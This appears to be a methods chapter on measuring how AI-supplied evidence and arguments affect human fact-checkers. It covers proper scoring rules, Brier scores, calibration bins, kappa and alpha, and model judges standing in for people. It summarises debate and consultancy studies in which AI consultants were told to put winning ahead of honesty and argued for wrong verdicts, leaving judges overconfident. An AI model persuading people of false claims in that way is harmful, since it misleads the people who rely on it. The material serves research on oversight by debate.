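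Small slips of a slider also matter near its midpoint. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) had people judge whether personal stories were true on a slider from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful). People were also asked to place the slider at −20 and at 33 as an attention check. A few reported that it might have shifted slightly after they submitted, so the study accepted positions within two points of those targets. A two-point shift hardly changes a confidence of 40, but it can turn a weak "truthful" into a weak "deceptive". Separate buttons for the verdict, like the invented team's, avoid this problem.

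The ends of such a scale can distort results too. Loconte and colleagues found that people deviated more from an AI's judgement when the AI was more confident, especially when it judged a story deceptive. But a confident judgement leaves more room on the scale for disagreement. Someone who ignored the AI and placed the slider at random would land an average of 25 points from a judgement of 0 and 50 points from a judgement of +50. The scale may explain part of the pattern.

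### Paying for honest answers

Some people will exaggerate their confidence or enter a number without thinking, and the wrong payment rule can make this worse. Suppose a study pays 1p per percentage point of confidence when the verdict is right and takes away the same amount when it is wrong. A judge who is 70% sure earns 28p on average by entering 70%, but 40p by entering 100%.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, people earn most on average by entering what they really believe. For example, a study could start from 10p per claim and deduct 10p times the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If a judge believes that the chance of being right is *p* and enters *c*, the expected squared gap is

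*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. The judge who is 70% sure keeps 7.9p on average by entering 70%, 7.5p by entering 90% and 7.0p by entering 100%.

Exaggerating by 20 points costs only 0.4p per claim, or 8p over 20 claims, so few people will notice the incentive by themselves. Telling them plainly that honest answers earn the most probably helps more. The invented team's bonus depends only on the verdict, so its judges have little reason to think hard about the slider.

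### Two conditions with the same accuracy

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between confidence and the result (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over all verdicts, so lower is better. The judge who called the false claim about Joe Torre true with 80% confidence gets 0.8² = .64 for that verdict. A right verdict with the same confidence would get 0.2² = .04. Someone who enters 50% every time gets .25, a useful reference point.

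Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that judges in the invented study use only a few values:

| Condition | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passages | 75% | 1,680 | 1,260 (75%) | .1875 |
| B: model's argument | 90% | 840 | 672 (80%) | .170 |
| B: model's argument | 70% | 840 | 588 (70%) | .210 |

The overall score in B is the average of .170 and .210, which is .190, so A is slightly better. Judges in A are perfectly calibrated, but their confidence never changes, so it can't be used to sort their verdicts. Judges in B are overconfident by five points on average (80% confidence against 75% accuracy), but their more confident verdicts are right more often.

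The Brier score combines these differences, and a formula can separate them. Group the verdicts by stated confidence. For group *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all verdicts, *f*ₖ the stated confidence and *a*ₖ the share that is right, and let *a* be the overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The sum with the plus sign is the calibration error. The sum with the minus sign measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels, and it lowers the score because such differences are useful. The last term depends only on overall accuracy. The formula gives 0 − 0 + .1875 = .1875 for A and .005 − .0025 + .1875 = .190 for B.

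B's weakness is easier to repair, because relabelling the confidence levels could fix it but could not improve A's score. If the editor learned to read every "90%" as 80%, B's calibration error would disappear and its score would fall to .185, which is better than A's.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of .5 means that confidence doesn't help to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. In A, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is .5. In B, 53.3% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones have 90% confidence. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 0.533 × 0.6 = 32% of pairs, and 49.3% are ties, so the AUC is .32 + .247, or about .57.

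How the software handles ties is worth checking. The formula printed in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives ties no credit, although the paper describes .5 as the chance level. Under that formula, B would score .32 and A zero. Ties are especially common with a 1-to-5 scale.

The team can be much surer about discrimination than about the Brier scores. If all the verdicts were independent, the gap between 80% and 70% right in B would be almost five times its standard error, while the .0025 gap between the two Brier scores would be about a third of its standard error. This evidence is too weak to support a claim that passages produce better confidence ratings.

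### Calibration curves and their bins

Real judges use many more values than 70% and 90%, so researchers usually sort the ratings into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plot the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. To get a single number, many average the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of ratings. Steyvers and colleagues use this measure, called the *expected calibration error*. It is zero in A and five points in B.

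The measured calibration error depends on how verdicts are grouped into confidence bins. Suppose half the verdicts have 90% confidence and are right 75% of the time, while the other half have 70% confidence and are right 85% of the time. In a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so calibration looks perfect. With a separate bin for each half, the error is 15 points.

Very narrow bins hold so few verdicts that chance alone moves the points off the diagonal. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives four verdicts with 75% confidence, the share that is right will differ from 75% by about 16 percentage points on average. A condition with fewer verdicts can look worse calibrated for this reason alone.

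People favour round numbers, so a bin edge at exactly 80% can move many verdicts from one confidence bin to the next. A team should therefore fix its bins before it sees the results, show how many verdicts each contains, and use the same bins in every condition. It should also report average confidence minus accuracy, which needs no bins.

### What pooled verdicts can hide

The table above doesn't show who gave which confidence. Each of the 84 judges in B may have entered 90% for ten claims and 70% for the other ten, or 42 judges may have always entered 90% and the other 42 always 70%. The pooled AUC is .57 either way. In the second case, though, confidence doesn't distinguish a judge's correct verdicts from that judge's incorrect ones. It only distinguishes more accurate judges from less accurate ones.

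Calibration can mislead in the same way. If one judge always enters 90% and is right 60% of the time, and another always enters 60% and is right 90% of the time, their average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, even though each judge is badly calibrated.

Scoring each judge separately would help, but 20 verdicts per judge are too few for a calibration curve. Steyvers and colleagues had 40 per person and calculated the AUC for each participant, but they pooled all participants to calculate the calibration error because the data were too sparse. The AUC also cannot be calculated for a judge who gets every claim right, because there are no wrong verdicts to compare with the right ones.

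A hypothetical team adds two predictors to its model of whether a verdict is correct. The first is the judge's average confidence, and the second is how far the judge's confidence in a given verdict is above or below that average. The coefficient on the second predictor shows whether people are right more often when they are more confident than usual.

### Debate and consultancy on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports the most detailed recent results on calibration with AI arguments. The researchers surveyed 650 people, shortlisted 158, and ended up with 68 judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

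Each judge gave a verdict on a claim, with a confidence from 0 to 100, and then went through three rounds of consultancy or debate. In consultancy, the researchers chose the model's side at random, and the judge had to write a reply in each round. The researchers also instructed the consultant to put winning ahead of complete honesty. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, which judges couldn't open. Judges then gave their verdict and confidence again. A session took about 11 minutes, and the analysis covers 448 sessions each of consultancy and debate.

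The first two rows of this table come from the paper. The third is *a*(1 − *a*), the score a group would get by always entering its own overall accuracy.

| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts right | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | .272 | .231 | .266 | .335 |
| Score for always entering the group's accuracy | .233 | .210 | .237 | .240 |
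| Difference | .039 | .021 | .029 | .095 |

After consultancy, accuracy was almost unchanged, but the Brier score was far worse than the .25 judges would have scored by always entering 50%. A group that is right 60% of the time would score .335 if it entered 91% confidence in every verdict. Debate improved the score, but a little over half of the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than better confidence ratings. Judges would still have scored better by entering 70% after every debate.

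The consultant's choice of sides probably explains much of the damage. In roughly half of the sessions, the consultant agreed with the judge's first verdict, and the published figures imply that this verdict was wrong in about 90 of those sessions. These judges then read three rounds of argument supporting their wrong verdict. Accuracy doesn't measure this harm because the verdict was wrong before and after. In condition B of the invented study, the model chooses its own side and is right 75% of the time, so the effect should be smaller.

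How confidence is converted into probability matters because the calibration plots treat the 0-to-100 ratings as the chance of being right. If some judges entered 0% to mean that they were guessing, their scores on those verdicts would average .50 instead of .25. People are more likely to be guessing before they have read any arguments, so part of debate's improvement could come from fewer low ratings. This can't easily explain why the score got worse after consultancy. Reading 0 as a guess and 100 as certainty would turn a rating of 80 into 90% and make the overconfidence at the top of the scale look worse.

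A more serious weakness is that the researchers didn't randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Starting accuracy and Brier scores were similar in the two formats, so the selected judges weren't much better at judging claims unaided. But they had practised, and careful readers may get more out of arguments. The gap of .104 between the final Brier scores is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the judges rather than the format.

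Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, but the paper's test of whether the effect depended on belief gave a *p*-value of .13, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than those figures suggest. The evidence on climate is even more limited. The abstract gives debate an advantage of 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate claims, but according to the appendix only model judges assessed the climate claims. The Brier scores above apply to people judging claims about COVID-19.

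In an earlier experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also found that human judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy. Debate led to higher accuracy at every minimum confidence the researchers set for keeping a verdict, which is close to what the editor needs.

### When AI help raises confidence more than accuracy

Even without AI, people tend to be somewhat overconfident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answering yes-or-no questions on their own were right 66% of the time and estimated their chance of being right at 70% on average. A five-point gap like the one in condition B therefore doesn't show that the AI caused any overconfidence. The team has to compare it with the gap in the baseline condition.

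*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores on questions like those in law-school admission tests by about three points, while people overestimated their scores by about four. To tell whether confidence rose more than accuracy, researchers also need to know how far people overestimate without AI, because the three points are a change and the four are a gap at one moment. The paper reports that the gap widened with AI. Asking people to estimate their total score is quick, but it doesn't show whether they know which of their answers are wrong.

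The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues separates the AI's answer from its explanation. They had 27 people solve up to 16 puzzles each, and recorded an answer and a confidence rating at three stages.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by 13 points and left confidence roughly unchanged. The explanation, either text or a heatmap of the image, then raised confidence by 0.2 without improving accuracy. This increase is statistically significant (*p* = .010) but small. Some of it could come from considering the same puzzle three times, because everyone saw the stages in the same order and nobody considered a puzzle a third time without an explanation.

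Explanations don't always have this effect. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from a law-school admission test, of which the AI answered 60% correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read explanations by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. A person can check a verbal argument step by step, which may be harder with a description of a visual pattern. Fact-checking with source passages is probably closer to the logic questions. But participants rated their trust in the AI, not their confidence in their own answers, so the experiment can't show whether that confidence rose more than their accuracy justified.

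To study what makes an AI's answer convincing, Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people in their main experiments read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They measured the models' own confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. In distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, the models' confidence had an AUC between .75 and .78, compared with about .59 or .60 for the estimates of people who read ordinary explanations. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but people got very little of it from those explanations.

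Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine. Confidence rose with each increase in length. Averaged over all the models, the AUC was .54 for long explanations and .57 for bare statements, with moderate evidence that the two did not differ. This is another reason for the invented team to keep both kinds of evidence to about 150 words.

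The size of the overconfidence in this study is harder to interpret. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone with an accurate idea of how often a chatbot is right on ordinary questions could look overconfident on this set. The low AUC doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on people's average confidence.

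People also reported lower confidence when the explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved.

However, people's own answers did not become more accurate. On a four-option exam question, someone who knows that the AI is probably wrong must still choose among three other options, and these participants had little knowledge to help them choose. With a true-or-false claim, someone who correctly decides that the verdict is wrong also knows the right answer. Honest wording could therefore improve accuracy more in a study like the invented one, but that needs a separate test.

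The worst outcome for an editor is high confidence in wrong verdicts. Si and colleagues also found this among judges who read ChatGPT's explanations. The invented team should therefore report average confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts, and for claims the model in condition B got right and those it got wrong.

### Using confidence to weight votes

The team in the invented study could combine the 14 verdicts on each claim in each condition into one, most simply by majority vote. Giving more weight to confident judges can improve on this, because stated confidence helps a group use what its members know, as *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) describes. But weighting helps only if judges tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In condition A, everyone enters 75%, so the weighted result is the same as the majority vote.

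If judges' errors are independent, true and false claims are equally common and judges are equally accurate on both, the best way to combine verdicts is to weight each by log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is its probability of being right. Suppose one judge in condition B calls a claim true with 90% confidence, and two call it false with 70% confidence. Using their stated confidence as *p*, "true" has a weight of 2.20 and "false" a total of 1.69, so "true" wins. But verdicts with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time in this condition. The correct weight for "true" is therefore 1.39, which is less than 1.69, so "false" should win.

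The team can prevent this by estimating how often verdicts at each level of confidence are right on one set of claims, then using those rates to weight verdicts on another set. The team also needs judges who use the scale in roughly the same way. Otherwise, people who enter 100% for everything will dominate the vote, regardless of their accuracy.

The same issue arises when people decide how much weight to give an AI's advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows, in theory and in an experiment on visual judgements, that a less accurate AI can help people more if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose someone working alone is right 65% of the time. If they always copy an AI that is right 75% of the time and always equally confident, they will be right 75% of the time. Suppose another AI is confident on half of the claims, and is right on 90% of those and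 50% of the rest, or 70% overall. If the person follows this AI only when it is confident, they will be right 77.5% of the time, assuming their own accuracy is the same on both halves.

Independent errors are the hardest requirement to meet when judges read AI-supplied evidence. All 14 judges of the Torre claim in condition B read the same false paragraph. If it convinces most of them, their errors are far from independent, and weighting votes by confidence gives the most influence to the judges the paragraph convinced most. The team should check the weighted vote separately on the 30 claims the model got wrong, and use a plain majority if weighting makes the results on those claims worse.

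## Comparing human verdicts with model verdicts

The invented team needs 252 people to compare its three conditions. A language model could read the same claims and evidence and return verdicts within minutes, at very little cost. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models in their experiments on debate.

Developers who test a new ranker every week can't recruit people each time, so many use a model judge instead. Some also tune the evidence system on the model judge's outputs, as Perez and colleagues did with their sentence-picking agents. This tuning makes the system better at convincing the model, but it helps people only if they respond to evidence in much the same way as the model does.

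### Verdicts, accuracy and rankings

A model judge can match people by giving the same verdict on each claim, by being right equally often, or by ranking evidence systems in the same order. A developer choosing between two of these systems needs only the order to match, but someone who wants to know which claims will mislead readers needs the individual verdicts to match.

A person and a model can be equally accurate but disagree on many individual claims. If the person is right on the first seven of ten claims and the model on the last seven, both score 70%, but they agree on only four claims. People and a model can also both do better with the same ranker even though their accuracy differs. For example, people might score 60% with one ranker and 75% with another, while a model scores 85% and 95%.

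A model judge can agree with people on almost every claim and still rank two systems in a different order. Suppose that, over 100 claims, the majority of people are right on 75 with ranker X and 72 with ranker Y. The model gives the majority's verdict on 96 claims with each ranker. If it is wrong on the other four with X and right on the other four with Y, it scores 71 with X and 76 with Y, so it places Y above X even though people did better with X.

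On true-or-false claims, two judges' accuracy can't differ by more than the share of claims on which they disagree. Agreement of 96% therefore allows an error of up to four points for each ranker and up to eight points in the difference between them, which is more than the six-point difference the invented team wants to detect.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of claims on which two judges give the same verdict. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for chance:

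κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge said "true" just as often, but on claims picked at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the answers are split between "true" and "false". Suppose two judges agree on 88% of claims. If each says "true" half the time, *P*ₑ is 50% and kappa is .76. If each says "true" 90% of the time, *P*ₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% and kappa is only .33. The lower value shows that the judges could have agreed on most claims without reading them. But it doesn't prove that they judged badly, since with so few "false" answers a handful of disagreements can lower kappa a lot. A team should publish percentage agreement, kappa and how often each judge said "true".

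*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) gives a real example in which raw agreement was higher on one question and kappa was higher on the other. Two master's students in biotechnology assessed 100 outputs from models that check health claims. They agreed on 69 outputs about whether the verdict was correct, with a kappa of .265, and on 56 about whether the evidence supported the verdict, with a kappa of .391. These figures imply that chance alone would produce 58% agreement on the verdicts and 28% on the evidence. Chance agreement was higher on the verdicts because the students thought most of them were wrong.

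Correlation is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement when judges give scores. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, describe a model that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be .95 while its kappa is .45, because it ranks the answers nearly as people do but gives them different scores. Of the 54 models they tested, 36 had a correlation of at least .80 with people, but only 27 of those also passed their test of agreement.

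Kappa compares two judges who assess the same items. In the invented study, each claim has 14 judges, and any two judges share only a few claims or none. *Krippendorff's alpha* can handle this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the share of verdict pairs on the same claim that disagree, and *D*ₑ is the same share for pairs drawn from all the verdicts. For numerical ratings, alpha can give large gaps more weight than small ones.

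In condition B, people gave the verdict the argument supported 86% of the time when that verdict was right and 58% when it was wrong. If those rates held for every claim, two people who read the same argument would agree about 70% of the time, so *D*ₒ is about 30%. About 60% of all verdicts in B are "true", so *D*ₑ is 48% and alpha is about .37.

### Two judges who are right 70% of the time

After the COVID-19 debates in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time. The two might seem interchangeable. But if their mistakes were unrelated, they would give the same verdict only when both happened to be right or both happened to be wrong:

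0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 = 58%.

The researchers had GPT-4o judge the same claims that people had judged and found 67.9% agreement. They tested this against 50%, but 58% is the more demanding comparison. With 448 sessions, the standard error is a little over two points, or somewhat more because each person judged several claims, so the ten-point excess over 58% is unlikely to be due to chance.

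These three percentages imply that the person and GPT-4o were both wrong in about 14% of sessions, compared with the 9% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o was wrong on about 47% of the claims the person got wrong and 23% of those the person got right. Some claims are probably harder for everyone, and the same misleading argument may convince both people and models. Still, GPT-4o was right on more than half of the claims people misjudged, so its mistakes are a poor guide to which claims mislead people.

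In consultancy, agreement between GPT-4o and the human judges was only 52.2%. It rose to 64.7% when the researchers gave GPT-4o the judge's profile, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. In debate, agreement stayed about the same with the profile, at 66.1%, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose above that of the human judges, to between 77% and 79%.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy for people and for every kind of model judge. But the size of the advantage varied, from 10 points for people to 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. A team that relied on Qwen would have chosen the right format but expected almost twice the advantage that people got from it.

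### How often people agree with each other

Agreement of 68% between people and a model could be poor or excellent, depending on how often two people agree on the same items. Researchers call agreement between people the *human ceiling*, and should report it beside the agreement between people and the model.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, compared human and model verdicts on a different task, choosing the better of two AI-written research reports. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and had five of them judge each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

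A model can exceed the "ceiling" because individual people are inconsistent. Suppose 70% of experts prefer the more popular report in every pair. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with 70% of them. On that assumption, GPT-5.5's agreement with experts was close to the best possible. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%. The task had no ground truth, so agreement with experts was the only available standard.

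For factual claims, a model judge can pass both this test and a test of accuracy and still be a bad substitute for people. A model that always copies the verdict of the argument in condition B would be right on 90 of the 120 claims (75%), the same accuracy as people. It would agree with individual people 0.75 × 86% + 0.25 × 58% = 79% of the time, more often than people agree with each other.

On the 30 claims where the argument is wrong, however, the copying judge is always wrong, while people without evidence are wrong 46% of the time. A team that used this judge in place of people would therefore estimate over-reliance at 54 points instead of 12. The comparison with people has to include a separate check on the claims that the evidence system got wrong.

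Agreement between people varies greatly between tasks. In the study by Han and colleagues, the average kappa between two people was .801. Their annotators were trained professionals who had passed a pilot, and they only had to compare an answer with a reference answer. In the study by Deka and Singh, students assessed biomedical claims, and their kappa was between .155 and .391 on all four questions.

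Deka and Singh also had two model judges assess the outputs. The models' kappa with the students ranged from .107 to .653 on whether verdicts were correct and whether evidence supported them. This comparison used only outputs on which the students agreed. Those were probably easier, so the models might have done worse on the full set. When people agree as rarely as these students did, researchers should first fix the question or the training, since nobody can tell from such answers whether a model judge is good enough.

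### Checking a sample of the model's verdicts

Teams that use a model to judge thousands of claims usually have people check a small sample. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano to classify claims from AI-written encyclopedia articles as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. One person then checked 99 verdicts against Wikipedia, 33 from each class. Sampling by class makes sense when one class is rare. In the largest set of articles, only 1.2% of claims were refuted, so a simple random sample of 99 would contain about one refuted claim.

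The person's totals were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 lacking evidence. Saeed and Razniewski say the disagreements largely cancel out in these totals. That is fair for "supported", which changed by four, but "refuted" fell by more than a quarter.

The bigger difficulty is that errors can cancel in an equal sample without cancelling in the full collection. The model judge classed 68.4% of all claims as supported, so each of the 33 sampled "supported" verdicts stands for about 2% of the collection. If just one of those 33 claims were really false, the estimated share of false claims would almost triple, from 1.2% to about 3.3%. A team should therefore weight the results back:

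estimated share = Σ *w*ₖ*h*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the share of all claims that the model puts in class *k*, and *h*ₖ is the share of the sampled claims in that class that people judge to be false.

High agreement among model judges can hide large differences in how strict they are. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) had three models check 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to YouTube videos. All three agreed on 87.7% of the claims, but the share each judge called unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%. (These rates probably describe only part of the collection, because judges who agree on 87.7% of claims can differ by at most 12.3 points over the same claims.) Agreement was high mainly because most claims were supported.

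A majority vote wouldn't resolve that difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with each other more than 96% of the time, so they would nearly always outvote the stricter GPT-5.2. Adding a judge that makes the same mistakes as another does little to improve a panel, even if the two come from different companies.

The human check in this study also used balanced samples. In one, Gemini 3 Flash had flagged 51 of 101 claims as unsupported. The annotator agreed with 46 of those flags and found no unsupported claims among the other 50, which gives 95% agreement. But finding none in 50 is compatible with up to about 6% of passed claims being unsupported. If the model flagged 5% of a large collection, the true share of unsupported claims could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the claims the model passed, so a team that wants the overall rate should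 check more of those.

### The same debates before people and models

Carro and colleagues provide the fullest direct comparison. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known scientific development over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each of the 507 people saw one debate or consultancy and gave a verdict before and after.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028, corrected for multiple tests) among 92 of these people. Nineteen of them switched to the right statement and four switched away from it. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

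The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, since that group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups read debates and gave a second verdict before discussing them with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all 324 people, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points. Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different pair of statements on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

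The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the two headline results suggest. Final accuracy differed by nine points, with a standard error of about eight. The changes in accuracy differed by 19 points, with a standard error of about nine, which is better evidence. But average pay was £16.93 an hour for the debate and £11.48 for the consultancy, and the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check after reading the arguments.

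Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. After the experiment, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3% (*p* = .028 for the gain under each method). After the debate, weighting corrected the verdict in a net two groups out of 72, which could easily be chance. Real discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but it raised average confidence from 66 to 71.

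Models that read the same debates reacted in very different ways:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (the group of 92) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
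| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Among the models, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Much of Gemma's fall comes from a bias towards whichever argument comes first. Its verdicts were correct 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second. Anyone using a small model as a judge should present each pair of arguments in both orders.

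The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy. To get judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote a false belief about the topic into the model's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while the accuracy of people who really held the false belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given similar instructions, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Because the models were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it for strong reasons, the results may depend on how each model balanced the two, and a model playing a sceptic may not change its answer when a real sceptic would.

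Majority voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs did not significantly improve accuracy (50.5% to 53.8%), and seven copies did no better. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personal profiles.

Confidence was also related to accuracy differently in people and models. Keeping only the people who were at least 75% confident after a debate raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had been told a false belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so keeping only their most confident verdicts would lower accuracy.

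A team might have concluded that debate does harm if its only judge had been Claude Sonnet 4, but would have concluded that it helps if the judge had been GPT-5.2. The COVID-19 study found the same order for every judge, but that result evidently doesn't carry over to other claims and models. Model judges are still useful for finding broken displays and discarding clearly bad evidence systems, but people should make the final choice between two good systems.

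The invented team should give a model judge the claims without evidence before relying on it, even for early tests. A model that judges 85% of claims correctly from memory can't show how passages affect people who judge 60% correctly without them. The team should also avoid using the model that wrote the arguments in condition B, because it has already produced a verdict on each claim.

### Adding model verdicts to a small human sample

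Model verdicts can still make a human study more precise, as long as the human verdicts correct the model's bias. Statisticians call one way of doing this a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers use the same idea under the name *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate of people's accuracy is

*M*_all + (*H* − *M*_sample),

where *M*_all is the model's accuracy on all the claims, and *H* and *M*_sample are the accuracy of people and of the model on the claims that people also judged.

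The invented team could apply this to FoolMeTwice, which has thousands of labelled claims beyond the team's 120. Suppose people judge a random 120 of 1,200 claims and are right on 75% of them, while the model is right on 82% of the same 120 and on 80% of all 1,200. People's estimated accuracy on the full set is then 80 + (75 − 82) = 73%. The model doesn't have to be as accurate as people, but the claims people judge must be a random sample of the full set, or the team must weight them as it would a sample drawn by class.

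The gain in precision depends on how often the person and the model agree on individual claims. For a single human verdict with 70% accuracy, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. When the person and the model are equally accurate, the variance of the difference between them equals the share of claims on which they disagree. In the COVID-19 debates, they disagreed on 32% of claims, so the formula would give a noisier estimate than the human verdicts without GPT-4o. At 70% accuracy, the formula helps only when they agree on more than 79% of claims.

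A safer version gives the model's verdicts a weight λ:

*H* + λ(*M*_all − *M*_sample).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. With the best λ and a very large number of model verdicts, a team can replace a share *r*² of the human judgements, where *r* is the correlation between the person being right and the model being right. For the COVID-19 debates, *r* is about .24, so GPT-4o could replace at most 6% of the human judgements, even though it is just as accurate as people. If GPT-4o and people agreed 90% of the time at the same accuracy, *r* would be .76 and GPT-4o could replace up to 58%.

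The team has to estimate the correction separately in each condition, so people still have to judge a sample of claims in both. Suppose the model judge is two points less accurate than people in condition A, who see the passages, and ten points more accurate than people in condition B, who see the arguments. The right corrections to the model's accuracy are +2 and −10 points, which average −4. Applying that average to both conditions would make A look six points worse than it is and B six points better.
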